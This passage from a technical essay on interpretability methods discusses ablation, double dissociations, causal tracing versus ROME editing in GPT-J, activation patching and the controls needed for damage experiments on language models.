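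More troublingly, damage to a single place may produce both patterns. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, built a simpler network with only two sets of connections, one from spelling to meaning and one among the semantic features. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. After damage to the spelling connections, most of the 100 simulated patients had more trouble with abstract words, but at every level of damage some had more trouble with concrete words. Damage to the connections among features nearly always impaired concrete words more.

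A researcher who happened to examine two suitable patients from the first group would have found a double dissociation, even though both had damage to the same connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes the same point about a network with a single mechanism, where apparent double dissociations come from the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers can avoid this error by repeating the damage many times and reporting the whole distribution of results.

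Larger networks are less prone to such accidents. Bullinaria found that random damage often produces convincing double dissociations in small networks, because a single unit can have a large effect on the output. As the network grows, these fade into single dissociations. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, but the "super weights" that Yu and colleagues found show that a single weight can still have an enormous effect, so size alone doesn't rule out such accidents.

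By these standards, Han and colleagues' double dissociation between language and formal reasoning holds up fairly well, because it was averaged over many tasks and six models. The crossover between pruning and 3-bit rounding in the distilled Llama-70B is much weaker, because half of it depends on two recall questions.

### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

An intervention can change a model's output about a fact without touching the place where the model stores it, because the information passes through other parts of the model on its way to the output. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

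The first method, causal tracing, locates a fact. It takes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In this example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the normal output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

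$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" rose to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.5. A high value suggests that those layers carry the information.

The second method, ROME, changes a fact by adding a single component to the down matrix of one MLP, so that the model gives a false answer instead. Hase and colleagues measured its success as the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

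The tracing effect, which was meant to show where a fact is stored, barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the two had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success across facts and layers, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet an edit at layer 6 changed them.

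These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average success rate was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the high success rates are informative on their own, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also found the mismatch with other editing methods, measures of success and models.

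They did find a connection when they changed the task to resemble tracing, so that the edit had to restore the true answer despite the noise. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did. The noise may be part of the problem, because it is another kind of spoofing. When Li and Janson hid the subject in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of noise, tracing gave sharper results. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. In the middle layers, where little seemed to happen, the average effect fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. A useful next test would be whether this sharper version predicts the success of edits any better.

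Removing a layer, like editing one, does not by itself show whether the layer stores a fact. If the fact must pass through that layer on its way to the output, removing the layer will break recall, whether the layer stores the fact, passes it on or only keeps the vectors in a usable form.

### What can an ablation test?

Geiger and colleagues state the limit formally. In their theory of causal abstraction, researchers explain a network with a simpler causal model and check that both respond alike to matching interventions. The simpler model behind an ablation has only three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$, and a switch $Z$ that is 1 if the researcher has ablated the part and 0 otherwise:

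$$Y=\begin{cases} D(X) & \text{if } Z=1 \text{ and } X \text{ belongs to the affected task}\\ M(X) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$M$ is the intact network's behaviour and $D$ is the impaired behaviour that the researcher predicts. Experimenters often forget that the formula also requires the network to behave exactly as before on inputs outside the affected task, which a test of mathematics alone can't confirm.

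The switch also has only two positions. If a network solves (7 + 5) − 6 by first computing 12, nothing in the three-variable model represents the 12. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how it uses it.

Activation patching can test whether a part of a network represents a specific fact about the input. The researcher runs the network on a second input, copies the value of one part, and inserts it into the run on the first input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sees four shapes and has to answer "true" if the first pair and the second pair both match or both don't. The right answer is "false" for triangle, triangle, triangle, square, where only the first pair matches, and for square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where only the second pair does. If a part represents whether the first pair matches, copying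 its value from the second run into the first should change the answer to "true", since both pairs would then count as mismatched. Neither input gives that answer on its own, so the change would be hard to explain as general damage to the network.

The same approach would work for arithmetic. Suppose that the first problem is (7 + 5) − 6, with the answer 6, and the second is (4 + 9) − 8, with the answer 5. The result of copying a part from the second run into the first depends on what it holds:

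| What the part holds | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The sum in brackets | 13 − 6 = 7 |
| The number to subtract | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| The final answer | 5 |
| Nothing that differs between the problems | 6 |

Ablating the part might cause a wrong answer in each of the first three cases, so ablation could not tell them apart. Patching has weaknesses too, since the inserted value can be inconsistent with the network's other activations, and a backup component can mask the patch's effect. But patching and removal produce different errors, so patching is a useful independent check.

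### Controls for a damage experiment

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the brain activity of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed the 1% of weights that seemed most important across all three languages, spread evenly over the layers. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by 60%. The researchers openly acknowledge that their experiment lacks some controls.

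The damage to the models was extreme. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the perplexity of about 150,000 that would result from giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. After that much damage, the model's internal vectors were unlikely to predict anything well.

Cui and colleagues included the most common control, a model with randomly chosen weights removed, which shows that the number of missing weights isn't the cause. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) uses a similar control to study the false statements that models make when two kinds of input, such as text and an image, conflict. Ablating the heads that seemed to cause these errors made the errors rarer, whereas ablating the same number of random heads, in five draws, left the error rate near normal. That control is more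 convincing because the predicted effect was an improvement, which general damage would be less likely to produce.

When the predicted effect is a loss, random removal of equal size is too lenient, as it was for MathNeuro. Cui and colleagues say that a clean test would also match the overall damage. In a made-up example, the results might look like this:

| Weights removed | Perplexity | Mathematics score |
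|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 80% |
| The chosen 1% | 12 | 20% |
| A random 1% | 7 | 79% |
| A random 15% | 12 | 22% |

The chosen weights are merely important to the model in general when compared with random damage that raises perplexity by the same amount. They seem to be where the model does mathematics only when the comparison is with removing a random 1% of weights. Perplexity is an imperfect measure, since some damage ruins mathematics but barely changes perplexity, but matching on it would rule out the simplest alternative explanation.

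Cui and colleagues also recommend removing different fractions of the weights. Finding a fraction whose removal impairs mathematics but leaves recall and ordinary text intact is more informative than making a single large cut after which everything fails. Partial damage can also differ in kind from complete removal. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) simulated a moth's sense of smell and injured up to 60% of its neural connections in steps. Ablation had different downstream effects from injuries that only weakened the signals, so they warn that ablation may be a poor stand-in for natural injury. Similarly, a researcher can't assume that removing a transformer layer has ten times the effect of weakening it by a tenth.

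In the other half of their experiment, Cui and colleagues removed weights that mattered mainly for English, mainly for Chinese or mainly for French, and tested each damaged model's predictions for listeners of all three languages. In the Mistral model they use as an example, each removal did the most harm to predictions for listeners of the matching language. The amount of damage alone can't easily explain this pattern, since no single removal was the worst for all three groups. The separation was partial, as the English and French removals each affected predictions for the other language's listeners more than predictions for Chinese listeners.
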